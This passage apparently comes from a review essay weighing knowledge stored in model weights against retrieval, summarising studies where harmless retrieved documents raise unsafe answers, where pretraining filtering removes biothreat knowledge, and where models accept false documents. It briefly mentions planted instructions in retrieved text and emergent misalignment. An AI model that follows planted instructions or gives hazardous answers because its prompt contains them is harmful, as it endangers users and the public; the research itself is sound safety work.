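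A later experiment found a less general effect. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves so that differences in search quality couldn't affect the results. They asked five open models harmful questions in four ways: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents.

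All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the answer. Documents that were merely on the same topic clearly increased unsafe answers only in Qwen2.5 7B. In most of the other models, the rate was roughly at its original level or lower. Random documents produced the fewest unsafe answers, so prompt length alone can't explain the increase. But part of that improvement came from models saying they couldn't find the information rather than refusing to provide it.

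The two studies show that safe documents can make some models less safe, but not that they usually do. The models tested are also small or a few years old. Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Developers can't assume that a model that refuses harmful questions on its own will still refuse them with documents in its prompt, so they have to test the combination they plan to release.

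Retrieved text may also contain instructions or false information that an attacker has planted there.

### Information left out of training

Developers can also try to prevent harmful answers by keeping hazardous subjects out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text that software had filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the subject and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

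The filtered models also resisted learning the missing subject when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times as quickly. It seems much easier to keep a subject out of the weights from the start than to suppress it in a finished model.

But the filtering couldn't stop a model from using the same kind of information in its prompt. When given a passage containing the answer, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on questions about the subject. Adding a safeguard after pretraining reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards held up in every test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds.

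### What this means for each position

One argument for training facts into the weights is that a model can use them to check what it reads, and these results support it. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the models could flag false documents only because they already knew the right answers. A small model that has never learned any medicine would have nothing to compare the documents with. An LMLM learns to copy whatever value its database returns, so a false entry is likely to appear in its answer. Knowledge in the weights provides only weak protection, though, since even leading models accepted most of the plausible errors.

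An outside store has a clear advantage for hazardous knowledge, because anyone who can use a model with that knowledge in its weights may be able to extract it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave such knowledge out of the weights and connect the model to a restricted database only for trusted users. But restricting the database offers no protection if other users can paste the same text into the prompt, or if the model can find it on the open web.

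A memory table such as Engram's is trained on the same text as the rest of the model, so filtering a subject out of that text should keep it out of the table too. None of these experiments tested a model with such a table, so it is unknown whether a false passage in the prompt would override facts stored there less often than facts in ordinary weights.

### Tracing a failure and undoing it

Supporters of retrieval can reply that its failures are easier to trace and undo than those of training. The software can log every passage that enters a prompt, and the model can cite its sources. If a passage turns out to be false, someone can delete it from the datastore, and the model's weights will not have changed. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general, stays in the weights until developers train it away.

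Retrieval also makes it easier to test what caused a failure. A developer can remove a suspect passage from the prompt, ask the question again several times to allow for chance, and see whether the failure disappears. To test a training document in the same way, the developer would have to retrain the model without it.

A log is less useful when nothing in it looks wrong. Llama 3 8B gave most of its unsafe answers when its prompt contained documents that no reviewer would have removed. A false claim in a prompt can also have later effects if an agent saves it in its notes, passes it to another agent or acts on it. Luo and colleagues raise this concern about long-running systems.

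Researchers could test whether failures from training or from retrieval are easier to manage by adding the same new documents to two copies of a model, training one on them and letting the other retrieve them. The documents would include known errors, misleading passages and harmless text on sensitive subjects. Two equally skilled teams would then have the same time and budget to find failures, trace their causes and repair them, without knowing in advance where the problems were. The tasks should include agents that keep notes, because without notes a retrieved passage may stop affecting the model once it is no longer in the prompt.

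The most important result would be the number of serious failures left after the repairs, including any the repairs caused. The retrieval copy might fail more often at first but still end up safer if its team could find and remove the causes quickly. Being able to read the retrieved passages would be much less of an advantage if most of the copy's failures came from passages that looked harmless.
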